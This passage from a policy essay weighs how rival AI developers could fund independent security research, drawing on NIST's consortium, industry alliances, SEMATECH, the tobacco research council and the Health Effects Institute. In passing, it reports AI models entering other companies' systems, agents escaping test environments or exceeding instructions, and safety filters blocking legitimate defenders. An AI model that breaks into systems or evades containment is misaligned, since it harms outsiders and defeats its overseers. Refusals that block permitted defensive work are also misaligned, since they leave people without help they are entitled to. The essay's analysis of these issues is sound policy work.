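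The American government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest of these bodies, the NIST AI Consortium. NIST set it up in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, including the main frontier developers, universities, banks and campaign groups. Its first working groups covered subjects such as red-teaming, capability tests, and safety and security. Members have mostly advised NIST on its voluntary guidance.

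Of the existing bodies, NIST's is the closest in legal form to a research consortium. Its members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and outside partners. American law allows the laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and buildings under such a contract, but not to pay the partners. Members therefore bear their own costs, and a university planning a long experiment has to find the money elsewhere. NIST also cannot order members to disclose anything. The consortium's size probably makes them less willing to do so voluntarily, because no company will want to tell 200 other organisations how somebody nearly stole its model weights.

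A newer body, the Appia Foundation, works on the step after guidance. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, its purpose is to turn international standards into detailed criteria that an outside assessor can check. These criteria would again be a way of checking known protections. They would help auditors, who currently have few agreed criteria to apply to a frontier developer, and might make it easier for one country to accept another's assessments.

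### An alliance without the three best-known developers

On 27 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face attack, the chip company NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nearly 40 companies joined at the start, as Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reported. By October the list of partners in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* had grown to about 120. It includes Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but still not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. (Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, is on the list.)

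Muncaster found no clear reason for the three absences. The companies may have stayed out because the alliance has a political position as well as a technical programme. NVIDIA wants policymakers to avoid blanket restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also has a commercial interest in these models, because people who run them on their own machines need chips. The three absentees earn most of their AI revenue from models that they keep closed, but this cannot fully explain their absence, because Google and OpenAI have released some open models too.

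NVIDIA bases its main argument on the attack. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate it with closed AI tools, the tools' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. This is good evidence that defenders need capable models without delay, but weaker evidence that the models must be open, because a developer of closed models could verify defenders in advance and switch off the filters for them.

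The alliance's members mainly contribute software that they have already written:

- NVIDIA has released a research framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test, trace and audit.
- HPE contributes to a pair of tools, SPIFFE and SPIRE, that give every program or agent a cryptographic identity. A server can then refuse to deal with any agent that cannot prove what it is.
- Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a file format for model weights. Some older formats allow a file to run hidden code on the computer that opens it, whereas a Safetensors file cannot.
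- Microsoft's MDASH sets several AI agents to look for bugs in software, argue over what they have found, and prove which of the bugs an attacker could exploit.

Some of this is directly useful for the projects discussed earlier. For instance, a common permission system for agents would need a way to establish identity. Publishing the tools also deals with free riding, because each company gives away something it has already paid for and loses little if others do not reciprocate. But the collection contains only what some member had its own reasons to build, so donations will not produce an expensive tool that nobody has started on.

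NVIDIA calls on companies and governments to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and red-teaming tools, which is quite close to what a consortium would do. But the founding statement mentions no joint fund or research staff. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers had to take part and that the industry needed rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions. John Strand, who owns a security firm, suspected that many such initiatives were attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate.

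### The letter of August 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did sign the next joint initiative, an open letter that OpenAI published on 27 August calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defence. Many members of the alliance signed it too. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reported more than 100 signatories, and SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130. The number later passed 150, according to TechInformed.

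In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and give users and programs only the access they need. They ask security companies to test their products continuously against the strongest AI models and share intelligence about threats. They want governments to pay for the defence of essential services that cannot afford their own, and frontier developers to provide access to models, training, hands-on support and "significant funding".

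The signatories attached no figure to that phrase, as The Korea Times pointed out, and made no financial commitments. The money would go chiefly to under-resourced defenders of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and water companies, rather than to research, and would presumably buy equipment and expertise. The signatories also ask developers to invest in authorised testing and to build tools for monitoring AI systems, but each developer would do this for itself, and nobody proposes a common budget.

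Some of the signatories would profit if others took their advice. Several of the largest sell the AI models or security products that the letter recommends, and the developers among them make the models that increase the danger. But much of the advice would earn the signatories nothing, such as telling companies to install overdue software updates, use cheaper models for routine checks and keep the expensive ones for the hardest problems. A seller can also be right about the need for its product, as Hugging Face discovered when the closed tools failed it. The conflict of interest matters more when choosing what to research, since a company that sells AI-powered scanners has little incentive to find out whether a cheaper method would work as well.

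Rival developers issued another joint warning in December 2026, this time with American security agencies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat* (2026) links the timing to AI companies' discoveries about weaknesses in existing encryption. Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models found flaws in some encryption methods. Its research included an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum standards. It is unclear whether the warning was a direct response to that work.

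The episode suggests that competitors can agree on a public position when they all face the same threat and the advice requires little of them. It also supports the earlier argument about early access to models. Anthropic's researchers used systems that nobody outside the company could buy, so an independent laboratory limited to public releases could not have repeated their work at the time.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

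Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a much more ambitious body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes his view that the funding should be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", so that it could attract the best technical staff and pay for computing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies.

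Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. FINRA is a private body, but its power comes from the law. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. The AI version would start without legal backing or federal supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

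*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies have not said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Without a law behind it, its strongest sanction would probably be expulsion, which would hurt a member only if customers or insurers required membership.

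*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's report, describes four planned tasks for the Authority, none of which is research. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out what the developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and accredit independent auditors.

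The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. NIST's AI centre already does some of this, but a few members thought it had too few resources and wanted to add further tests. The Authority could accredit auditors with only lawyers and administrators, but to run its own tests it would need skilled researchers, a lot of computing time and early access to models. Those are most of what a research laboratory needs, so the decision matters to anyone who hopes the Authority might one day do research.

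The companies have considered prominent outsiders for the Authority's leadership. 李 mentions the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a possible scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. It hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator has since claimed that it has already launched, but no company statement or report in a major outlet seems to confirm this, so it is safer to treat the Authority as a plan.

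Competitors already object to the Authority. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He is concerned about who writes the rules. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and the many open-model developers, but the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They might then have to meet requirements that three competitors had designed around their own products.

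A research consortium that publishes its results should attract less of this criticism, because a company can ignore a new defensive method more easily than a certificate that its customers demand. Cohere was a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI and is a partner in NVIDIA's alliance, so it evidently does not object to joint work in general.

### Giving defenders a product

The largest sums are in programmes that individual companies control. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and maintainers of open-source software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept this model off general sale because it was so good at finding security flaws. Participants, including Google and Microsoft, could use it to search important software for weaknesses and repair them before attackers found them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage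 credits, together with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, and the company has promised $1 billion of subsidised access under it. Public bodies, non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can use its specialised cyber models at reduced cost, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI also lets companies test their defences with authorised partners and report weaknesses privately, and it has promised to keep publishing security tools and findings.

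On paper, Daybreak is worth about a hundred times as much as the AI Safety Fund, but a dollar of credit may cost its provider much less than a dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's $1 billion is measured at list prices, that OpenAI spends 40 cents on computing for each dollar of list price, and that recipients use three-quarters of the offer. The programme would then cost OpenAI $300 million. The true cost would be lower if the computers would otherwise stand idle, and higher if OpenAI had to turn away paying customers. Some recipients will also become customers when the subsidy ends, so part of the spending would make sense as marketing.

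Researchers can do less with credits than with cash, because credits cannot pay a hardware engineer's salary or the rent on a test site. The company also keeps a good deal of control, since it decides which model to offer, what people may do with it and when the offer ends. These limits will hardly affect a hospital that wants to scan its own software, but they may soon hinder a research group that wants to show how an attacker could defeat the model's safeguards, because developers normally forbid that kind of use.

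A security consortium would also have a different focus from Glasswing and Daybreak, which help people find flaws in software that they use or maintain, such as the software on a hospital's servers. The consortium would spend much of its time on AI developers' own defences, for example on whether an insider could copy a model's weights or an agent could escape from a test environment.

The programmes still reduce losses to outsiders, and they can prevent attacks this year, while a new method for protecting weights might take five years. Credits can also support work that the donor does not direct if somebody else provides the cash and the management, as the British government is doing for its AI Biosecurity Lab. A consortium would need a lot of model access anyway, and it would be in trouble only if its members offered nothing but credits.

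### What the existing bodies lack

Access to the developers' systems is even scarcer than money, and recent progress has come from separate agreements between one company and the assessors it chose. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but they got less than that, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

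Apollo Research, which also holds one of the AI Safety Fund's grants, is among the four. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The arrangement already gives Apollo a view of one developer's internal work that no joint body has publicly offered its researchers or grantees.

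The table compares the joint bodies on the features a research consortium would need. "None announced" is a weaker claim than "no", because a body may have arrangements it has not made public.

| Body | Pooled cash for research | Own researchers | Access to members' systems | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund | Yes: over $10 million since 2023, including philanthropic money | None announced for the fund; outside grantees do the research | None announced for grantees | No terms announced |
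| Coalition for Secure AI | None announced at its founding | None announced; working groups write the guidance | None announced | Plans to issue guidance; no terms announced for research |
| NIST AI Consortium | No: members bear their own costs | NIST's staff, with experts from the members | Only what a member chooses to provide | NIST publishes guidance; other results depend on the agreement with each member |
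| Open Secure AI Alliance | None announced | None announced; members contribute their own tools | None announced | Tools are open; no terms announced for research |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | None announced; Hassabis wanted mostly industry money for testing | Undecided, like its role in testing | None announced | No terms announced |

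## What did SEMATECH, an earlier research consortium of rivals, achieve?

Rival American chip makers founded SEMATECH in August 1987. It had a large pooled research budget and its own researchers, a combination that no joint body in the AI industry has yet. Some members even let it test equipment on their production lines. Most members found it useful enough to keep paying after its federal funding ended by mutual agreement. Its effects on the amount of research and on the American chip industry's recovery are much less certain.

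### Members, money and staff

Japanese companies overtook American ones in chip production in 1985. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, the record of a symposium, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that the Americans compared factories and found the Japanese ones more productive. Japanese producers got 98 per cent of their wafers (the silicon discs cut into chips) through the production line, while American producers managed 80 to 90 per cent. Japanese factories also turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment. Japan's lead worried the US Department of Defense because its weapons depended on advanced chips.

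*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) lists SEMATECH's 14 founding members: AT&T, Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 per cent of American chip-making capacity. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

Each SEMATECH member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half a per cent. The Department of Defense matched the dues with up to $100 million a year, which gave the consortium an annual budget of roughly $200 million. Congress expected to pay for five years, but the federal money continued until 1996. By then the companies and the government had each contributed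 about $850 million.

About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were seconded from member companies for six to 30 months. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, puts the share at about 60 per cent and the typical stay at two years. GAO auditors interviewed 19 of the 79 secondees who had returned to their companies in the year to May 1991. Nearly all said they would go again, and 13 thought the experience had helped their careers. Member companies' executives also said SEMATECH's methods spread most easily from person to person, so the secondees were useful to their employers after they returned.

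### Why the members changed the plan

The founders had planned to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget inside SEMATECH, mostly on building and running a factory in Austin, Texas. IBM and AT&T would provide designs for memory chips, which the staff would use to work out better ways of making chips in general. According to Moore, some members expected this to give them the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The staff also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

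The members were also reluctant to show one another how they made their chips. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives this as the main reason SEMATECH turned to its members' equipment suppliers. GAO emphasises an internal 1989 study that found members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate, some suppliers might not have survived.

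These explanations are compatible. The study showed that suppliers needed help, and members could help them without giving away their own methods. If SEMATECH's engineers made an etching machine more reliable, for example, all members could buy the better machine and still keep secret the gases, temperatures and timings they used to run it.

SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, according to Irwin and Klenow. GAO's figures are slightly lower, but by either count about half the budget went to these projects by 1991. SEMATECH also developed common methods for testing equipment and a model of what a machine costs over its working life, so that members could compare products on the same basis. As a result, suppliers had to customise their machines less for each buyer.

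The suppliers competed with one another too, and did not want rivals to see their unfinished machines in a shared laboratory. SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own premises, and the suppliers generally kept the intellectual property.

Three members left over the new direction, LSI Logic and Micron in 1992 and Harris in 1993. They complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing better chipmaking processes and was giving money to equipment companies instead. Members could leave with two years' notice, so no company had to keep paying indefinitely for research it did not want.

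Some companies that never joined were also unhappy. T.J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chip maker Cypress, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club" (MIT Technology Review, 2011). GAO interviewed executives from ten non-members, and most said they could not afford the minimum dues. Most had gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, although half thought it was helping the industry at least moderately.

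SEMATECH at first tried to prevent free riding by keeping its results from non-members. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH also licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. Suppliers disliked losing customers, and SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991, although members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else. Such a head start is a reasonable reward for paying dues when the product is an etching machine, but it would be harder to defend for a security fix, since thieves could spend those months attacking developers that did not have it.

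### What happened to research spending

SEMATECH's mission was to help the American chip industry regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected it to show by then that a factory could make advanced chips with only American equipment. That would bring American equipment level with Japan's, but GAO noted that Japanese factories would still produce a higher share of working chips.

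The American industry did recover its market share, but Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work. GAO called SEMATECH's share of the credit "unclear" in an earlier volume of *Federal Research*, from July 1992.

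Irwin and Klenow tried to answer a narrower question, which was whether membership changed how much companies spent on research. They collected data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American companies, including six of SEMATECH's 14 members, and estimated an equation of this form:

$$
\left(\frac{R}{S}\right)_{it} = \delta M_{it} + \rho \left(\frac{R}{S}\right)_{i,t-1} + \text{company, year and age effects} + \varepsilon_{it}
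$$

Here $R/S$ is company $i$'s research spending in year $t$ as a share of its sales, and $M$ is 1 if the company was a member that year and 0 otherwise. The company effects account for some companies always spending more than others, and the year effects for booms and slumps that affect all companies. The remaining difference between members and non-members is $\delta$.

Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced a company's research spending by 1 to 1.8 per cent of sales. Using 1.4 per cent, they calculated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without SEMATECH. The spending figures include members' dues to the consortium, so spending in their own laboratories must have fallen by more.

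They concluded that SEMATECH had mainly saved its members from duplicating one another's work. Suppose that each of the 14 members would have spent $2 million testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for the same amount, total spending falls from $28 million to $2 million, and every member still gets the result. But spending also falls if each member cancels a $2 million project because it expects SEMATECH to cover the subject, and SEMATECH never does. In that case, less research gets done. Research budgets alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

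Avoiding duplication can even increase research spending. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can spend $20 million on a product that would earn $45 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $45 million, so neither begins. If they split the cost of the preliminary research, each spends $35 million and gains $10 million. Avoiding duplication has then raised total research spending from nothing to $70 million. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) uses a similar example to show that one cannot tell from a rise or fall in spending what kind of research a consortium did.

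Flamm and Wang also re-examined the data. They found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in producing semiconductors, and that one published estimate, a reduction of 1.04 per cent of sales, was about 100 times too large. They added 46 companies and five years of data, but the results varied a good deal with the choice of companies, years and statistical method, and the margins of error were often very large. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, although at the symposium Flamm had put the effect at about zero.

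The original sample may also have missed the members that gained most. It covered only companies whose main business was semiconductors, which excluded IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other members that also built computers. Flamm and Wang describe a doctoral thesis by John Horrigan, who studied how share prices reacted when SEMATECH announced technical progress. The announcements strongly benefited members that both made chips and used them in their own products, but did little for specialists such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to benefit too, which suggests they could free ride.

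### Did the members get their money's worth?

According to Flamm and Wang's summary, Link, Teece and Finan chose a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993, asked members what each project had been worth to them, and calculated a rate of return on what the members had paid. They did not measure benefits to anyone else or effects on the companies' research budgets.

The members had never kept consistent records of these benefits, so many of the answers were guesses. When a company would not guess, the researchers counted its benefit as zero, which probably made the return look too low. But members that had paid dues for years may have exaggerated their benefits. Intel, for instance, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, for an investment of about $17 million a year, but outsiders could not easily check this.

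Such studies are rare, partly because companies and consortium managers have doubted that they could be rigorous (Link and Finan, 1997, *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*). An AI consortium could make evaluation easier by asking members at the start what they already spend on each security problem and recording which members later adopt its results.

Flamm and Wang find the members' continued payments after 1996 more convincing. Under the matching arrangement, the companies had contributed about $100 million a year. In 1997, with no federal money, SEMATECH had a budget of about $160 million, according to Ham and colleagues. About $24 million of this was for an international project that foreign companies helped to fund, but even without that project the American members were paying more than before. This is good evidence that the research was worth its price to the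 companies that stayed. It does not show that the public got good value for its $850 million, and three of the founders had already decided that SEMATECH was not worth the dues.

### A consortium with longer-term aims

SEMATECH had an advantage because its members could use its work quickly. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which American companies founded in 1982, had more varied and longer-term aims, including research on superconductivity and computer-aided design. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992), MCC struggled to balance long-term research with members who wanted faster commercial returns. It later did more work on information networks and telecommunications.

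SEMATECH is a better precedent for AI security projects whose results members can use right away than for long-term research. According to a research proposal on Grantome, a database of grants, SEMATECH mostly worked with suppliers on projects lasting one to three years, and so provides no example of long-term research among rivals. Long-term results are also harder for members to use. A factory manager can order a more reliable machine as soon as it is on sale, but somebody at a member company has to spend years turning a long-term result into a product, and a company that wants quick returns may never assign anyone to do it.

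### What carries over to AI security

The AI projects most like SEMATECH's are confidential computing, secure hardware for model weights and prototype data centres. Developers could agree on what they need from suppliers and test the equipment together, without revealing how they train their models. However, many of SEMATECH's suppliers were small, single-product companies that needed their customers' help. NVIDIA, the biggest AI chip supplier, is in a much stronger position, so developers may have to persuade it to take part.

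A joint plan can also leave suppliers with products that nobody buys. In the mid-1990s SEMATECH's members and several foreign companies prepared to move from 200-millimetre wafers to 300-millimetre ones. They agreed on common standards, which reduced the number of systems for carrying wafers from ten to two. But the chip market slumped and the old wafers stayed useful for longer than expected, so the companies postponed their new factories. Some suppliers had spent $25 million or more to develop each machine, and those that had kept to the timetable lost the most. A company that designed a tamper-resistant module for AI developers would run the same risk, so asking those developers for binding orders would be sensible.

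Research on tampered models, or on how agents escape from test environments, would require the openness between competitors that SEMATECH's members had resisted. A 1984 law on cooperative research had reduced the legal risk of talking to rivals, and GAO reported that once the members began to talk, many discovered they were guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. AI developers may likewise be hiding some security methods that their rivals already use.

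SEMATECH's members also had a stronger financial motive to cooperate than AI developers do. Better manufacturing would increase their own profits, and they were all losing sales to the same Japanese competitors. Much of the benefit of AI security research would go to hospitals and other outsiders, and AI developers compete mainly with one another.

The federal match made joining even more attractive. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the symposium's session on SEMATECH, thought the consortium would probably not have formed without the government. In the earlier example of a $60 million security project, if the government paid half, the developers would pay $30 million to save $45 million.

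SEMATECH's history doesn't show whether companies would let a consortium investigate their failures, because it never had to ask Intel or IBM for information that could harm them so much. Its members chose when to discuss manufacturing problems, and a batch of bad chips mostly cost the company that made it. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the developer's internal records could help the victim sue.

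## How could developers pay for the research without steering it?

Developers can pay for research without steering it if the researchers can choose their questions, get access and publish results without a funder's consent. The simplest way to fund such research is to give several years' cash in advance to a body whose board the developers do not control. Developers could then not punish unwelcome findings by cutting the budget. They would still control access to their models and systems, however, and securing that access is probably harder than securing the money.

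### How funders influence research

Funders seldom need to threaten anyone to steer research, because a director who must ask them for next year's budget already knows which projects would annoy them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe similar pressures on the outside assessors who test AI models. An assessor may own shares in a developer, depend on it for regular contracts or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare these conflicts of interest with those of Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and that ignored signs of fraud.

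The founders of a consortium could guard against the main kinds of influence as follows.

| What a developer could influence | How it might do so | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Support work on outside hackers and oppose work on its own insiders | Independent scientists choose the projects; members may suggest topics but not veto them | Scientists may avoid topics that need a reluctant member's help |
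| Staff appointments | Block a known critic, or fill a team with its own secondees | The director hires; no company may supply more than a fixed share of a team | Secondees still expect to return to their employers |
| Access | Withhold the model or records that a project needs | Members agree to specific access in advance; the consortium publishes every refusal | A member can delay, or supply something less useful, without refusing |
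| Publication | Hold up a paper or ask for softer wording | Researchers have a contractual right to publish after a fixed period | Some security findings do need a delay, which gives a member an excuse |
| Continued funding | Hint that it will not renew | Members pay several years in advance and cannot reclaim the money | The pressure returns as the next renewal approaches |

Funders can steer a board even when they hold a minority of the seats. If companies have four seats out of nine and vote together, they need only one ally. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, a 2026 paper for the Technology Policy Institute, an American think-tank, Wallsten proposes giving donors no seats, no veto and no way to get their money back. Trustees' terms would end at different times, so nobody could replace the whole board at once. Drawing on earlier work in political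 science, he adds that founders have the most influence at the start, when they write the mandate and appoint the first board. To make the board's independence more credible, developers could let outside bodies, such as national academies of science, nominate the first trustees.

Publishing AI security research requires more careful rules than publishing in most subjects, since a paper on how to copy model weights could help a thief. The consortium could give members 90 days to repair a weakness and let them ask an outside panel to hold back technical details for longer, but give them no say over the conclusion. It could then announce, for example, that its researchers had copied the weights from three of five test systems, and describe the method once members had fixed the flaw.

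Publishing companies' refusals of researchers' requests would take little effort. A quarterly list could name the company, what the researchers had asked for and the reason it gave for refusing. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues for licensed outside verifiers and points out that the public knows about the summer's AI break-ins only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. Anthropic discovered that its models had entered three companies' systems only when it reviewed its records months later. A list of refusals would show where researchers had been unable to look, though it would not uncover incidents of that kind.

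### The tobacco industry's research council

In January 1954, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers promising to pay for research into smoking and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, looked respectable. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known cancer researcher and former university president. A board of outside scientists awarded the grants, and the recipients could publish their results. The council had spent roughly $300 million by the time it closed in the late 1990s.

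The problem was mostly the choice of research questions. A large share of the grants went to general biology, such as the genetics of cancer, and relatively few to studying what cigarettes do to smokers. Much of this was good science, but it let the companies point to their spending while maintaining that it was still an open question whether smoking causes disease. Yet when Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees for *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991), more than 90 per cent of those who replied believed that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases.

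The companies also interfered more crudely. Their lawyers chose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board, some of them to support the industry's position in court. Freddy Homburger, who had exposed hamsters to smoke for the council, later said its officials had pressed him to stop calling the resulting growths cancer and warned that he would get no more money if he didn't. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, and she counted the council as part of the scheme.

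An AI security consortium could fail in the same way without anyone falsifying a result. Its staff might publish excellent work on formal verification for ten years and never examine whether an employee of a member company could steal the model weights. Meanwhile, its members could cite the research budget whenever a legislature considered a new rule. A right to publish wouldn't help if nobody had studied the questions that could embarrass members, so the founders would need to write some of those questions into the charter.

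The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect. Tobacco companies wanted the harm from their product to stay unproven, but an AI developer loses a great deal if someone steals its weights, so it has good reason to want good research on theft. It would be more tempted to steer research on harm that its products do to other people, such as when an agent escapes from a test environment.

### The Health Effects Institute

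Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 because neither side trusted the other's science on exhaust fumes. The two sides usually share its core costs equally, and the companies divide their half according to how many vehicles or engines they sell in the United States. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, whom neither side could easily accuse of working for the other.

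One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which has had no part in the studies, reviews each final report and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with the report. The institute publishes results whichever side they favour and does not recommend policies.

Its best-known test came in the 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study, among others, when it proposed strict limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent check. A team led by the Canadian statistician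 Daniel Krewski got access to the records, audited them against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and re-ran the analysis in many ways. In 2000 it reported almost exactly the same result.

Vehicle makers had therefore helped pay for a study that strengthened the case for regulating them. Two years later, researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that a setting in a standard statistics program had exaggerated the effect of particles on daily deaths in another of the institute's large studies. The institute published corrected estimates that were at least a third lower, which suited the industry better than the EPA. Particles still appeared to increase deaths.

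The most useful feature to copy is probably the pairing of funders with opposite interests. Neither the EPA nor the vehicle makers could bias the research without the other noticing, and each had reason to keep paying so that the other would not become the only funder. Rival AI developers are not a good substitute, because evidence that the whole industry protects its models badly would embarrass all of them. A government that paid half the budget would have less reason to hide that evidence.

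The institute's subject was also easier to study in one way, because anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust. Researchers can study a frontier developer's internal network only if the developer gives them access.

### Evidence from many studies

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsorship affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their methods were no worse by the usual checks, so a reviewer looking only for technical mistakes would probably have missed the difference.

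Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since a company will not pay for a large trial unless it already expects the drug to work. That explanation is harder to defend for reviews of evidence that everyone can read. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with ten of the other 75.

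Sponsors also affect which studies get done. Fabbri and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 studies of this effect and found that companies tended to favour research on things they could sell.

These figures do not apply directly to a consortium, because most of them concern one company testing its own product. If five developers jointly pay to test a weight-protection device made by somebody else, they have no obvious reason to want it to pass. The medical evidence applies more closely when the consortium tests its members' own defences. Before such a test begins, the researchers should publish how many attempts the attackers will get and what will count as a successful theft, so that a disappointing result is harder to redefine as a success.

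### Dues, levies and endowments

Annual dues are the easiest arrangement to start, but also the easiest to abuse, because each member can object at every renewal. A levy sets the payment by formula, usually as a share of revenue, which at least removes the yearly argument about the amount. With an endowment, donors pay once and the consortium funds its work from the investment income.

For illustration, a levy of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annual revenue of about $135 billion would raise about $135 million a year, more than ten times what the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. If the founders copied SEMATECH's cap of $15 million per member, the two companies would contribute at most $30 million. The revenue figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which gives annualised revenue at the end of July (roughly, recent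 sales scaled up to a full year), and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which gives a similar measure for late September. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the two measures may not be exactly comparable.

Let $L$ be the yearly budget and $r$ the investment return after inflation. An endowment that pays $L$ for ever, and a trust that pays it for $T$ years and then runs out, would need

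$$
\text{endowment} = \frac{L}{r} \qquad\qquad \text{trust} = \frac{L\left(1-(1+r)^{-T}\right)}{r}
$$

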